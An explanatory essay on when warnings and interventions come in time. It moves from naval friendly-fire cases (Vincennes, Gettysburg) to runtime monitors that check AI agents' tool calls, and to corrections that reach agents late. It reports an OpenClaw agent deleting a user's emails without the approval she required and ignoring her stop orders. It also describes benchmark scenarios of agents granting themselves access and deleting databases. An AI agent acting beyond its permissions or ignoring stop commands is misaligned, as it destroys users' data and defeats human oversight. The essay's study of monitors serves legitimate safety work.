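An earlier challenge might have made the pilot turn away before he fired. After he fired, the crew had about two minutes to protect the ship by switching the gun to automatic, launching decoys and turning, but they were still trying to find out who the pilot was. They didn't know a missile was coming until a lookout saw it seconds before impact, when it was too late to avoid damage.

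The Navy responded to the attack on the Stark by making captains readier to fire. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), under revised rules of engagement, commanders in the Gulf did not have to wait to be shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and crews. Like lowering an alert threshold, this change makes a repeat of the Stark less likely but mistaken shots more likely.

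### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The plane was 27 minutes late, so it matched no departure the crew expected, and it was in the air for seven minutes. Captain Will Rogers, who was also directing two other ships and manoeuvring his own to compensate for a jammed gun, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the possible threat.

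The crew first labelled the contact "unidentified assumed hostile". An operator then picked up a military IFF code that Iranian F-14 fighters were thought to use, and announced that the contact was an F-14. The Airbus was not sending that code. The operator had pointed his query at the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow the Airbus, so he may have picked up another aircraft still on the ground. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

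The radio challenges were also a poor test of whether the aircraft was hostile. Seven of Vincennes's ten calls went out on a military distress frequency (243.0 MHz), which the airliner's radio could not receive. The other three went out on the civil distress frequency (121.5 MHz), but they addressed an unidentified aircraft by its ground speed, which differs from the airspeed on a pilot's instruments. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, blamed the airliner's crew in his endorsement of the investigation for failing to monitor the civil frequency and answer. Even if he was right, Captain Rogers could infer little from the lack of a reply.

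Silence after a warning is weak evidence that a contact is hostile if most airliners wouldn't answer either. Suppose, for illustration, that a captain gives a contact a 10% chance of being hostile and that hostile pilots never answer. If 90% of airliners would answer, silence raises the probability to 53%. If only 10% would, because most can't hear the calls or don't realise the calls are meant for them, silence raises it only to 11%. Repeating a call on a frequency the pilot can't receive gives the captain no further evidence.

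About three minutes before the launch, Rogers told his superior that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The superior agreed, on condition that Rogers warn it first. Rogers then let the aircraft come closer than 20 miles. US Department of Defense records put its closing speed at 5 to 6 miles a minute and his limit at about 10 miles. If the aircraft came any closer than that, he would lose the chance of a second shot and be within range of the missiles he feared. Waiting from 20 miles to 10 gained him 100 to 120 seconds. Waiting was the right use of the time he had, but nearly all the evidence he received during it was either the aircraft's silence or mistaken information.

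The most serious error came last, when the tactical information coordinator reported that the Airbus was descending. It was climbing, and had passed 13,000 feet when the missiles left. The crew had given Rogers the correct range and altitude until 06:53:45 Greenwich time, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away, and the first false report came shortly afterwards. Rogers gave the order to fire at 06:54:05. Investigators estimated that he decided 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report, although their own clock times leave slightly less than 20. The coordinator's last report came as the missiles were leaving the ship, too late to affect his decision.

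The false report therefore came well after the superior's agreement and just before the order. If someone had needed five seconds to read the altitude on a screen, three to call it out and five to make the captain reconsider, they could have corrected the report with a few seconds left before the order. The impact came 38 seconds after the order, so a "hold fire" might have worked even then. But three other people in the room supported the coordinator, perhaps because they had heard him, and the large screen had no trend arrow that Rogers could use to check what they said.

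Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the outcome. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles could still have attacked the ship, and Rogers testified that altitude was only one piece of information among many. That is plausible for the altitude alone, but Crowe judged the errors one at a time. A captain who heard that a contact was climbing, was inside a civil airway and had no military code might well have held fire, even if none of those facts alone would have stopped him.

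David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, had doubts that never reached Rogers. He later recalled that he could see the aircraft climbing and was astonished that Vincennes meant to shoot, but he told himself that a cruiser with better sensors must know something he didn't. Rogers had tactical command of Sides that morning, so Carlson would have had to contradict the officer in charge, and he had up to three minutes to do it.

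Crowe asked for changes that would make late corrections easier. He wanted one of two senior officers in the room to confirm or reject important reports, particularly those that change the tactical picture just before the captain fires. He also wanted the large display to show whether a contact was ascending or descending.

### Five minutes on USS Gettysburg

Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the carrier USS Harry S. Truman was recovering jets in the Red Sea after strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which ran the strike group's air defence, mistook two returning F/A-18 Super Hornets for anti-ship missiles and fired an SM-2 missile at each. Both crew members of the first jet ejected before it was lost, and the second missile narrowly missed the other jet.

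The Navy released its investigation of the Gettysburg shootdown in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the investigation found that the IFF (identification friend or foe) system had failed repeatedly and that the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, kept dropping out. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter and restored it only shortly before the engagements. It had operated with the strike group on seven of the previous 45 days.

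Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were labeled "unknown". According to Eyer, the ships were to shoot anything they had not positively identified as friendly, and the missile system blocks a shot only if it receives a friendly IFF reply. If he is right, a broken receiver removed the block without anyone noticing. He relied on informants and wrote before the Navy released its findings, so his details are less certain than the investigators'.

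At 11:25 p.m. a lawyer on the strike group's staff saw friendly symbols on a track the crew had labelled a missile. Then a caller on a voice circuit said, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that for almost five minutes after the first report, the battle watch captain gave no order to break engage, hold fire or cease fire. Both launches took place between 11:25 and 11:26.

| Moment | What an order could still prevent |
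|---|---|
| Before the first launch | All the engagements |
| First missile in flight | The first hit, if the crew cut off guidance in time, and the second launch |
| After the first hit | The second launch |
| Second missile in flight | A second hit |
| After the second missile missed | A shot at the third aircraft |

For the first jet, the call almost certainly came too late. The Aviationist's *Let’s Examine the Pilots’ Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024) places the jets 20 miles from the carrier and Gettysburg ten miles behind it, so the missile had 10 to 30 miles to fly. At around three times the speed of sound, that takes 20 seconds to a minute. The crew watched the missile turn towards them and survived by ejecting three seconds before it hit and destroyed the aircraft.

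The second jet was about a minute behind. The other aircraft were already calling mayday when the ship fired the second missile, and a "hold fire" order might still have helped during the seconds the missile was in flight. A battle watch captain who needed five minutes was therefore more than three minutes too late. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Washington Times (2025) reported that it deactivated before impact, while the crew saw its motor burn out and thought they had outrun it. Neither account attributes the miss to an order from the carrier.

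The crew of Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire. An order not to fire would have been in time at any point, and the lack of one did no harm.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports the investigators' view that the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet. A minute is enough to give an order, but hardly enough to confirm who was shooting at whom. The call "Stop shooting at us" did not identify the ship or the track. The strike group was also under real attack that night, so a general "hold fire" would have exposed it. Ordering "break engage" on one track would have been much less risky if the call had identified the track. The codeword for suspected friendly fire was "Bittersweet", and following it with a track number would have made the decision faster, much as the standard safety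 alert could have done for the controller near Washington.

The War Zone also mentions calls to cease fire that the crew ignored or did not hear. So there were probably two failures, one of delivery on the cruiser and one of decision on the carrier. Faster equipment would mainly help with delivery.

### Training and displays after Vincennes

The Vincennes shootdown led the Navy to fund a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran through most of the 1990s. Its psychologists tested training and displays on naval officers in simulated air-defence scenarios.

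Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained teams to pass on information before anyone asked for it. They tested about a dozen five-person teams before and after the training, comparing trained teams with a control group. In one version of the training, the leader also periodically told the team how he saw the situation. The trained teams performed better, and their members volunteered more information for every request they received. The leader's updates are particularly relevant to warnings because subordinates can't correct a leader's misunderstanding of the situation if they don't know what he thinks.

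Marvin Cohen and colleagues taught officers when to stop and question their assessment. Their "quick test" has three conditions: the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unusual or doubtful. If any of these fails, the officer should act at once. On Vincennes the last two clearly held, so whether to stop and question the assessment depended on whether the risk of delay was acceptable.

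Another TADMUS group built a display to support that judgement. It showed a contact's history, the evidence for and against each explanation of its behaviour, and a timeline of when each response would stop being possible. Eight pairs of commanding officers and tactical action officers went through four scenarios, two with the display and two without. They took more of the appropriate defensive steps on time when they had the display. These experiments show that officers can make better use of a few minutes. They provide less evidence about the last 20 seconds, and simulated scenarios can't reproduce the fear of being hit.

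Later naval work tried to direct officers' attention without adding alarms. In a 2005 study by Mark St. John and colleagues, 27 experienced Navy users monitored a crowded airspace. A program rated each aircraft's threat and dimmed the less threatening ones. With dimming, the users responded to threats 25% faster, and 25 of the 27 preferred the dimmed display. They checked the program's ratings themselves and reached much the same judgements about which aircraft were threats. Dimming also avoids interrupting someone who is already busy. But it would not have protected the jets near USS Gettysburg, because a program that misidentified them as missiles would have left them bright.

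### Warnings that juniors hold back

A display that reveals a mistake helps only if the person who sees it speaks up. The Navy expects sailors to provide "forceful backup", which means challenging a superior's error until someone corrects it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of forceful backup among the causes of the Gettysburg shootdown. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that people throughout the chain of command failed to spot warning signs or voice concerns, and trusted the ship's technology too much. The investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had the information and time to prevent the shootdown.

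Eyer gives two examples of failed warnings. An operator on Gettysburg identified the jet from its radar emissions and reported it by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough to get through. Each gave the warning once, in a form that was easy to miss, and had no sign that it had arrived.

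Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested whether AI agents do better. Their benchmark has 240 tasks, many drawn from real records such as accident reports, in which an agent works in a small team and one teammate causes a problem. In one, the agent has noticed a danger and has to persuade the third mate, a junior ship's officer who is reluctant to pass on the warning, to wake the captain.

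The difficult teammate follows a fixed script. Other language models label each of the agent's messages, for example as complying, challenging or hedging, and the label determines the teammate's next line. The teammate gives way only when two of these models agree that the agent has done what was needed. A task lasts three to eight rounds. Wu and colleagues score each model only on tasks it can solve alone with all the facts, so a failure reflects how it dealt with the teammate.

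Across 18 models and all eight kinds of teamwork problem, the model had recognised the problem before failing in 45% of the 5,094 failed runs. The share was between 61% and 88% for five kinds, including resisting unsafe pressure and keeping a distracted team on its main task. In 86% of the negotiation runs where the model gave in, it had first pushed back at least once. Wu and colleagues count only problems that a model mentions, so the true rate of recognition is probably higher.

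The leading models did well on direct safety questions and refused unsafe shortcuts in at least 93% of tests. In an earlier survey of 1,013 nurses and doctors, 79% said they would speak up if a doctor pressed for a lumbar puncture without a recent platelet count. Respondents may have overestimated their own courage, so the real gap could be larger. But the models also had an advantage over the sailors because they had no time limit. If each round of persuasion took 15 seconds, eight rounds would take two minutes, which is acceptable when a ship will run aground in half an hour. On Vincennes, there was time for one round, perhaps two, between the false report of a descent and the order to fire.

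## Monitors that must stop an AI agent before it acts

An AI agent does nothing between tool calls, unlike an aircraft on approach, which keeps moving while its crew decide. The software that executes the agent's calls can therefore hold each one until a check has finished. In principle, this lets a monitor prevent any harm that it can recognise in a proposed action, but many monitors check the agent too late or raise the alarm on the wrong step.

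### Where the check sits

A monitor can check a tool call before execution, the tool's result afterwards, or the whole run once it is over.

| Placement | Evidence available | What an alarm can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action, before execution | Task, history and the requested call | That action and all later ones |
| Tool's result | Also what the action did | Later actions only |
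| Whole run | Everything | Nothing in that run |

Only a check before execution can prevent an irreversible step, but it also has the least evidence, because the action has not yet had any effect. *Learn then Bet* and AgentTether are examples of checks that act after a tool has run. Such a check can still keep an agent from sending a confidential file it has just read, but once the file has been sent, the check can only limit what happens next. A tool's result can also contain the first sign of trouble, such as instructions to the agent hidden in a web page, so the check on the next call should consider earlier results.

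Checking a finished run can help an operator decide which passwords to change, but it comes too late to stop the agent. Benchmarks usually score monitors on finished runs. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) point out in *StepShield* that existing agent-safety benchmarks give one verdict per run, so a monitor gets the same score for an alarm on step 8 as on step 48.

A check on the proposed action works only if the software waits for the answer. If the agent carries on, the time available to stop it depends on how fast it acts. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, timed 65 gaps between the actions of a coding agent and found a median of 1.53 seconds. In the 14 seconds the operator in the disk example needed to respond, this agent would have taken about nine more actions. The agent used a small, fast model on small projects, so agents with larger models are probably slower.

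### What counts as in time

Three recent papers measure whether an alarm comes in time, and they can classify the same alarm differently. Let s<sub>r</sub> be the first step that violates the agent's instructions, s<sub>d</sub> the step on which the monitor first raises an alarm, and h the harm step. Felicia and colleagues use the Early Intervention Rate (EIR):

EIR = (runs with s<sub>r</sub> ≤ s<sub>d</sub> ≤ s<sub>r</sub> + 3) / (violating runs with any alarm)

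Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, count an intervention at or before the harm step, as a share of all unsafe runs:

timely recall = (unsafe runs with s<sub>d</sub> ≤ h) / (all unsafe runs)

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, require the intervention to come strictly before the first hazardous step:

pre-hazard recall = (unsafe runs with s<sub>d</sub> < h) / (all unsafe runs)

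Suppose an agent takes ten steps to tidy up a server. On step 5 it gives itself access to a database it was told to leave alone. An administrator could still undo this. On step 6 it deletes the database, which has no backup. The other steps are harmless. Here s<sub>r</sub> is 5, h is 6, and the EIR window runs from step 5 to step 8.

| First alarm | EIR | Timely recall | Pre-hazard recall | Database |
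|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, a harmless file listing | no | yes | yes | saved by a false alarm |
| Step 5, the change of access | yes | yes | yes | saved |
| Step 6, the proposed deletion | yes | yes | no | saved |
| Step 8, harmless tidying | yes | no | no | lost |

A monitor that always raised its alarm two steps after the deletion would have a perfect EIR but save none of the data. The three-step window makes more sense for damage that builds up, such as when an agent uses a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, because stopping it three steps late still prevents most of the loss. Felicia and colleagues chose the window as the time in which an operator or an automatic switch can halt the agent after an alert. But whether that response time is short enough depends on where the point of no return lies, which the EIR does not account for.

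Timely recall has the opposite weakness, because a monitor that stops every run on step 1 scores 100%. Only its false alarms on safe runs reveal the problem. Pre-hazard recall has the same weakness. It also doesn't count alarms raised on the hazardous action itself, even though a monitor that blocks that action before it executes prevents the harm.

The EIR also excludes runs in which no alarm fires, so a monitor that promptly detects one violation in a hundred and misses the rest scores 1. Multiplying the EIR by the share of violating runs detected gives the share of all violating runs with an alarm inside the window, which is a better measure.

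### Rules and judges on StepShield

StepShield, the benchmark behind the EIR, contains 9,429 generated runs of coding agents. Felicia and colleagues collected 127 incident patterns from security databases, published reports and agents they had monitored at work. They then told GPT-4o and Claude 3 to write runs of 3 to 20 steps in which the agent breaks the rules at a specified step. In a matched clean run, the agent does the same task properly. The main comparison uses only 216 of these runs, half of which contain violations. All 216 are based on patterns that nobody had used to develop the monitors. Each monitor examined one proposed action at a time, before it was executed.

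| Monitor | Violating runs detected | EIR | Share of all violating runs with an alarm in the window | False alarms on clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text-matching rules | 86.1% | 0.23 | 20% | 77.8% |
| 23 types of policy constraint | 24.1% | 0.08 | 2% | 25.0% |
| Language model as judge | 95.4% | 0.89 | 85% | 5.6% |
| Rules, with the judge for doubtful steps | 75.9% | 0.40 | 30% | 44.4% |

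The rule-based monitor had an EIR of 0.23, no better than the 0.24 for an alarm raised at a random step. On average, the monitor fired five steps before the violation because its patterns also matched harmless code. Adding the judge helped only partly, since the rules often fired before there was anything for the judge to examine.

Felicia and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy measures cannot reveal this failure. That is true in principle, but accuracy did reveal it in this experiment. The rules classified about 54% of runs correctly, barely better than a coin toss, while the judge classified about 95% correctly. Comparing two monitors with equal accuracy but different timing would make a stronger case for timing measures.

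The judge's results also depend heavily on the test set. On the 216 runs, it usually raised its alarm on the first violating step. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, it detected only 62% of violations, raised false alarms on 36% of clean runs and had an EIR of 0.59. With a window of one step instead of three, the EIR fell to 0.34. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because the clean runs in the larger one came from the templates used for development. But if the first violation may be irreversible, the one-step EIR is more relevant, although it still includes alarms raised one step late.

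In the smaller set, the judge's timing also varied with the type of violation. All of its alarms on destructive actions fell inside the window, compared with 72% of those on unauthorised increases in access. These percentages are rough because there were only about 18 runs of each type. A model wrote every run, and a violation planted on a chosen step may be easier to spot than one in a messy real log.

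### Training a monitor on the harm step

Gu and colleagues built the deadline into the training of their own monitor, StepSafe. For each unsafe run they marked the first visible sign of the risk, the step that breaks the rules, and the harm step. They then trained small language models to answer "continue", "ask" or "stop" for each proposed action, with a reward that depends on how close the harm is:

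| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sign, or in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the first sign to the violation | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| On the violating step, if harm comes later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the violation and the harm step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| On the harm step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Asking a question is the monitor's best response while the reply could still change the outcome, but it counts as a mistake on the step that causes the harm. The training compares each response only with other responses to the same proposed action, so correctly letting step 2 pass isn't penalised if the monitor later misses the harm on step 6.

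The evaluation covers 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. The table compares StepSafe with some of the other monitors and with general-purpose models in the same role:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped by the harm step | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
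| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75.6% | 48.7% |

ShieldAgent scores best on timing because it interrupts runs so often, including about two thirds of safe ones. The smaller StepSafe model stops more harms in time than StepGuard, the strongest earlier open monitor, and interrupts fewer safe runs. The larger StepSafe model stops about as many harms in time as Claude Sonnet 5 but interrupts twice as many safe runs. Scores that ignore timing hide late alerts, most clearly for Qwen3Guard. It flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs but only 24.4% in time, so more than four in ten of its correct alerts were late.

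Gu and colleagues also examined 1,260 unsafe runs in which the agent acted before the harm step. The larger StepSafe model first intervened at the harm step in 29.3% of them, intervened earlier in about 60%, and missed the other 10.9%. Some of the early interventions responded to a real sign of risk, and others were probably false alarms that happened to prevent harm.

These figures depend on where the harm step lies, which was determined by a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Gu and colleagues checked its placements by comparing each monitor's timely recall with its ordinary detection rate on the benchmarks' own labels. The two differed by at most 2.3 percentage points for 12 of 14 monitors. This check would reveal harm steps placed too early, because prompt alarms would then count as late, but not harm steps placed too late, which would make late alarms count as timely.

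### Pass, hold or block

A monitor that delays every call has to be fast, or people will switch it off. DreamGuard adds an average of 25 milliseconds per call. Lin and colleagues measured about 6.3 seconds for GuardAgent, an earlier monitor that reasons with a language model. Over 20 calls, DreamGuard would add half a second and GuardAgent about two minutes.

DreamGuard saves time by keeping a compact numerical summary of the run and updating it after each step, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history. From this summary and the proposed action it predicts the situation after the action and calculates two scores. One estimates the danger of the action itself, and the other combines that with the risk that has built up over the run. The decision rule is simple:

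- block, if the score for immediate danger reaches its threshold
- otherwise hold, if the combined score reaches its own threshold
- otherwise pass.

A hold interrupts the run for a more cautious response, for example a request for human approval.

Lin and colleagues set both thresholds from safe runs. For the hold threshold, they rank the runs by their highest combined score. With 99 runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th lowest of these scores. About 5% of new safe runs would then trigger a hold, provided they resemble the calibration runs. When they calibrated DreamGuard on runs from the *SafetyDrift* benchmark, its false-alarm rate on other runs from that benchmark was 3.7%. With the same thresholds, it was 29.4% on AgentDojo, a benchmark with different tasks.

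Timing varies just as much. On *SafetyDrift*, where risk builds up over several steps, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe runs. The test set may have been tiny, since 26 out of 27 is 96.3%. On ASSE-Security, where harm often comes in a single action, DreamGuard intervened at some point in 77.2% of unsafe runs, but before the first hazardous step in only 34.8%. The 42-point difference includes an unknown number of interventions on the hazardous action itself, which would still have been in time.

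Other monitors can seem to warn earlier because they raise more false alarms. TRACES intervened before the hazard in 48.4% of unsafe ASSE-Security runs, but it also raised alarms on 36.1% of safe runs, compared with 9.8% for DreamGuard. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 73% and a utility rate of 90%, the best combination among the monitors tested.

### Disagreement about when to interrupt

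All of these monitors need examples in which someone has marked the right moment. Marking it seems possible for plain violations. StepShield's reviewers agreed well on the first violating step, with a kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). However, the reviewers were among the paper's authors, and the model that generated the examples had instructions about where to put the violation.

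It is much harder to say when a struggling agent needs help. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three annotators the same instructions and the same 56-action run, in which a coding agent got stuck on a bug and eventually fixed it. They marked each action at which someone should tell the agent to pause, reflect or clarify. One flagged 8 actions, another 6 and the last 15. No action got a flag from all three, and only six got two. Modgil measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

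α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance = 1 − 0.2738 / 0.2874 ≈ 0.047

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

Agreement between annotators gives a baseline for judging a monitor trained on one person's labels. A common measure is F1, which is twice the number of flags two annotators share, divided by the total number of flags they made. The closest pair made 8 and 6 flags and shared 3, for an F1 of 6/14, or 0.43. Another pair shared none and scored zero. A monitor that scored 0.43 against one person's labels would match that person as well as the closest pair matched each other. A much higher score might only mean that the monitor had learned that person's habits.

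This evidence comes from three people and one run, so the exact value may not hold elsewhere. One annotator had to start again with clearer instructions after flagging 53 of the 56 actions. Alpha also counts flags on neighbouring actions as disagreement, even if either would have been early enough. Annotators who flagged actions 33 and 35 would both be right if the harm came at action 40, but this run had no harm step to judge them against.

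For irreversible actions, the harm step is therefore a better training label, because other people can check it against the log. An alarm is then in time if it comes between the first visible sign and that step. Identifying the first sign, on which StepSafe's reward depends, still takes judgement, and so does choosing between asking and stopping. Modgil's annotators agreed less than chance would predict on when to ask the agent for clarification. StepSafe's labels come from a language model, which may be more consistent, but it can also repeat the same mistake.

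When there is no harm step, Modgil suggests training on the share of annotators who would interrupt at each moment, rather than on one person's yes-or-no judgment. But if one in three annotators would interrupt, it is still unclear whether interrupting would help.

### Alarms that never stop

Some monitors add up signs of trouble over a run, and their timing can fail for reasons unrelated to labels. Modgil's own monitor kept a score of the agent's apparent frustration, which rose with errors and other signs of difficulty, and raised an alarm whenever the score was at least 0.7. In five recorded runs, it raised alarms on 39–80% of all actions. Modgil first attributed this to agents that didn't recover from setbacks, but later found that the replay software had set the time between actions to zero, so the score never faded with its intended half-life of 150 seconds. The monitor also had no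 rule that could register a recovery.

Modgil then replayed 20 runs with different gaps between actions:

| Gap between actions | Runs that reached the threshold | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 s | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 s | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 s | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 s | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 s or more | none | 0 |

The same agent behaviour therefore produces a constant alarm or almost none, depending only on the agent's speed. The alarm threshold is 0.6 above the baseline. Suppose each action adds an average of 0.03 to the score. If the agent acts every 1.53 seconds, the score loses 0.7% of its height above the baseline between actions. It would level off at 0.03 / 0.007, or about 4.3, which is far above the maximum of 1, so the alarm stays on. If the agent acts every 60 seconds, the score loses 24% between actions and levels off at about 0.12 above the baseline,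 so the alarm never fires.

A constant alarm doesn't help the operator decide when to act, yet it would score very well on timely recall because it is already on when the harm step arrives. A simple remedy is to fire only when the score rises through 0.7, and not again until it has fallen below 0.5. The monitor then fired between zero and three times per run, but still not when the annotators wanted to interrupt. Page's method from quickest change detection, which counts observations instead of seconds, gave the same alarms at every gap, but it also fired far too often on these runs. Modgil has since narrowed the claim about real agents. In shorter, slower sessions with larger models, the score never reached its maximum.

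### Whether acting on the alarm helps

An alarm can come in time and still be useless if the available response does more harm than good. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this on simulated robot arms controlled by AI models. They saved the complete state of the simulation at regular points in each attempt. From these points, they either let the robot carry on or made it perform a short recovery movement first, and counted how often it then succeeded. They ran 128,340 continuations from 1,562 attempts.

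Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues come close to measuring a point of no return directly. They call a saved point recoverable if the estimated chance of success from there is at least 50%. In one set of 66 failed attempts, only 14 had a recoverable point if the robot carried on as before, compared with 34 if it could also use the recovery movement. The median last recoverable point also moved from step 44 to step 64, in attempts that time out at step 220. However, the same movement made recovery less likely in some other conditions.

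They then calculated whether a monitor is worth obeying if every alarm stops the attempt and resets the robot. The highest false-alarm rate at which this still pays is

f* = p / (1 − p) × d × c × (T − t) / (Δ + C)

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures detected, c the cost of one step, T − t the number of steps saved by stopping a failure early, Δ the direct cost of a needless reset, and C the usual cost of completing a task without a monitor. All costs are in units of one reset. For a monitor that fires when the robot arm has stopped moving for too long, p was 13.7%, d was 88%, and each detected failure saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets. With Δ at 0.94 and C at 0.30,

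f* = 0.159 × 0.88 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1%

The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so obeying it did more harm than ignoring it. Even if a monitor recognised every failure at the start, obeying it would help only if its false-alarm rate were below about 3%.

Good timing scores can be misleading. Another monitor, which reads the control model's internal activity, passed every detection and timing criterion on all three of its evaluation sets, but following its alarms added half a reset per completed task. It was set to raise false alarms on 5% of successful attempts and raised them on 26.5%. Across all the real monitors, results on five detection and timing criteria were favourable in 61 of 75 cases, while the comparison with never intervening was favourable in 0 of 15. These cases overlap, so the counts are not independent evidence.

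Every failure in these simulations was a timeout, so a missed alarm wasted time but broke nothing. That makes the results a poor guide to irreversible actions. If every failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and every alarm came early enough to prevent it, the break-even rate in the example would rise from 1% to about 11%. Acting on the monitor's alarms would then be worthwhile, even with its false-alarm rate of 7.25%. When an alarm triggered the recovery movement instead of a reset, the overhead fell by a factor of between 3 and 13, although no monitor clearly did better than never intervening in the two main conditions.

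### Which actions to check

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, proposes three criteria for deciding where to invest in real-time detection: the stakes of the action, its reversibility, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do. Stakes and reversibility determine how much harm follows if an alarm comes late, while affordances determine whether the agent can cause that harm at all. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete it.

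By these criteria, a payment to a new recipient needs a check before execution, while an edit to a draft with a version history can be reviewed later in the log. Cost is rarely a reason to skip checks, since StepShield's judge costs about 30 cents per 1,000 steps. A better reason is that false alarms stop the agent needlessly. If one action in 20 is irreversible, limiting stops to those actions avoids most needless stops and keeps the chance to prevent irreversible harm.

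The monitor still has to keep track of the steps it allows. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, and only the link exposes the file. Checking that last step is early enough to prevent the exposure, but the monitor needs the history to determine that the file is confidential.

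## Corrections that reach AI agents late

A correction sent to an AI agent as a message works only if the agent reads it and acts on it in time, whereas a monitor that checks an action before execution can stop it without the agent's cooperation. The message may wait unread until the agent finishes its current step, arrive out of order, or reach the agent after it has built further work on the error.

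### A correction that waits unread

In a hypothetical pipeline, one agent reads invoices and passes the bank details to a second agent, which pays the suppliers. Three minutes into the run, at 3:00, the first agent finds that it passed on a wrong account number and sends a correction. The second agent reads messages only between steps, and its current step is a script that checks a batch of invoices and then pays them. The script starts at 2:30, makes the payment at 6:00, and ends at 6:30.

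| | Reads messages between steps only | Also checks just before paying |
|---|---|---|
| Correction sent | 3:00 | 3:00 |
| Correction delivered | 3:01 | 3:01 |
| Correction read | 6:30 | 6:00 |
| Payment | goes to the wrong account at 6:00 | waits for the right account |
| Latest delivery that still helps | 2:30 | 6:00 |

The correction was sent with three minutes of lead time and arrived one second later. It then sat unread for almost three and a half minutes, so the agent read it 30 seconds too late. Even instant delivery would not have helped, because the agent would still have read the correction at 6:30.

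If the script checks for messages just before the payment, the same correction arrives with almost three minutes to spare. If corrections arrive at random moments during the four-minute step, this check lets seven in eight arrive in time for the payment, while none would without it. Only those that arrive in the last 30 seconds are too late. Splitting the work into one-minute steps would help nearly as much, since any correction delivered by 5:30 would then be in time. The position of the check matters because a check at 5:00 would miss everything that arrived in the following minute.

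Agents built on language models usually read new messages only at the start of each call to the model, because the model works from the text it receives then. In the *Async-RBench* test system (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), for example, an agent sees another agent's result only when the software includes it in the next call.

### Telling an agent to stop

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved, but it started deleting anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she twice ordered it to stop, in different words, then ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in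 a post quoted by Fortune (2026). The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports that the agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

The first message to fail was the original instruction to wait, which the agent had received on time but apparently lost. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the software compresses the earlier text into a summary, which can leave out an instruction before it is needed. This probably happened to Yue's instruction. The same workflow had run for weeks on a small test inbox, which put much less text into the window.

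Yue's orders to stop also failed, but it is unclear whether the agent read them late or read them and carried on. An agent that reads messages late needs to check for them more often, while one that reads them and carries on needs a stop command that the model cannot overrule. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* cites a user's claim that the single word "stop" aborts whatever OpenClaw is doing. Yue had sent variations on it, but never the word alone. If the claim is right, the software acts on the single word but leaves the model to interpret anything longer. Like the people who called for a ceasefire near USS Gettysburg, she could not tell whether her order had got through. She stopped the agent by running to the computer, so her response time depended on how far away she was.

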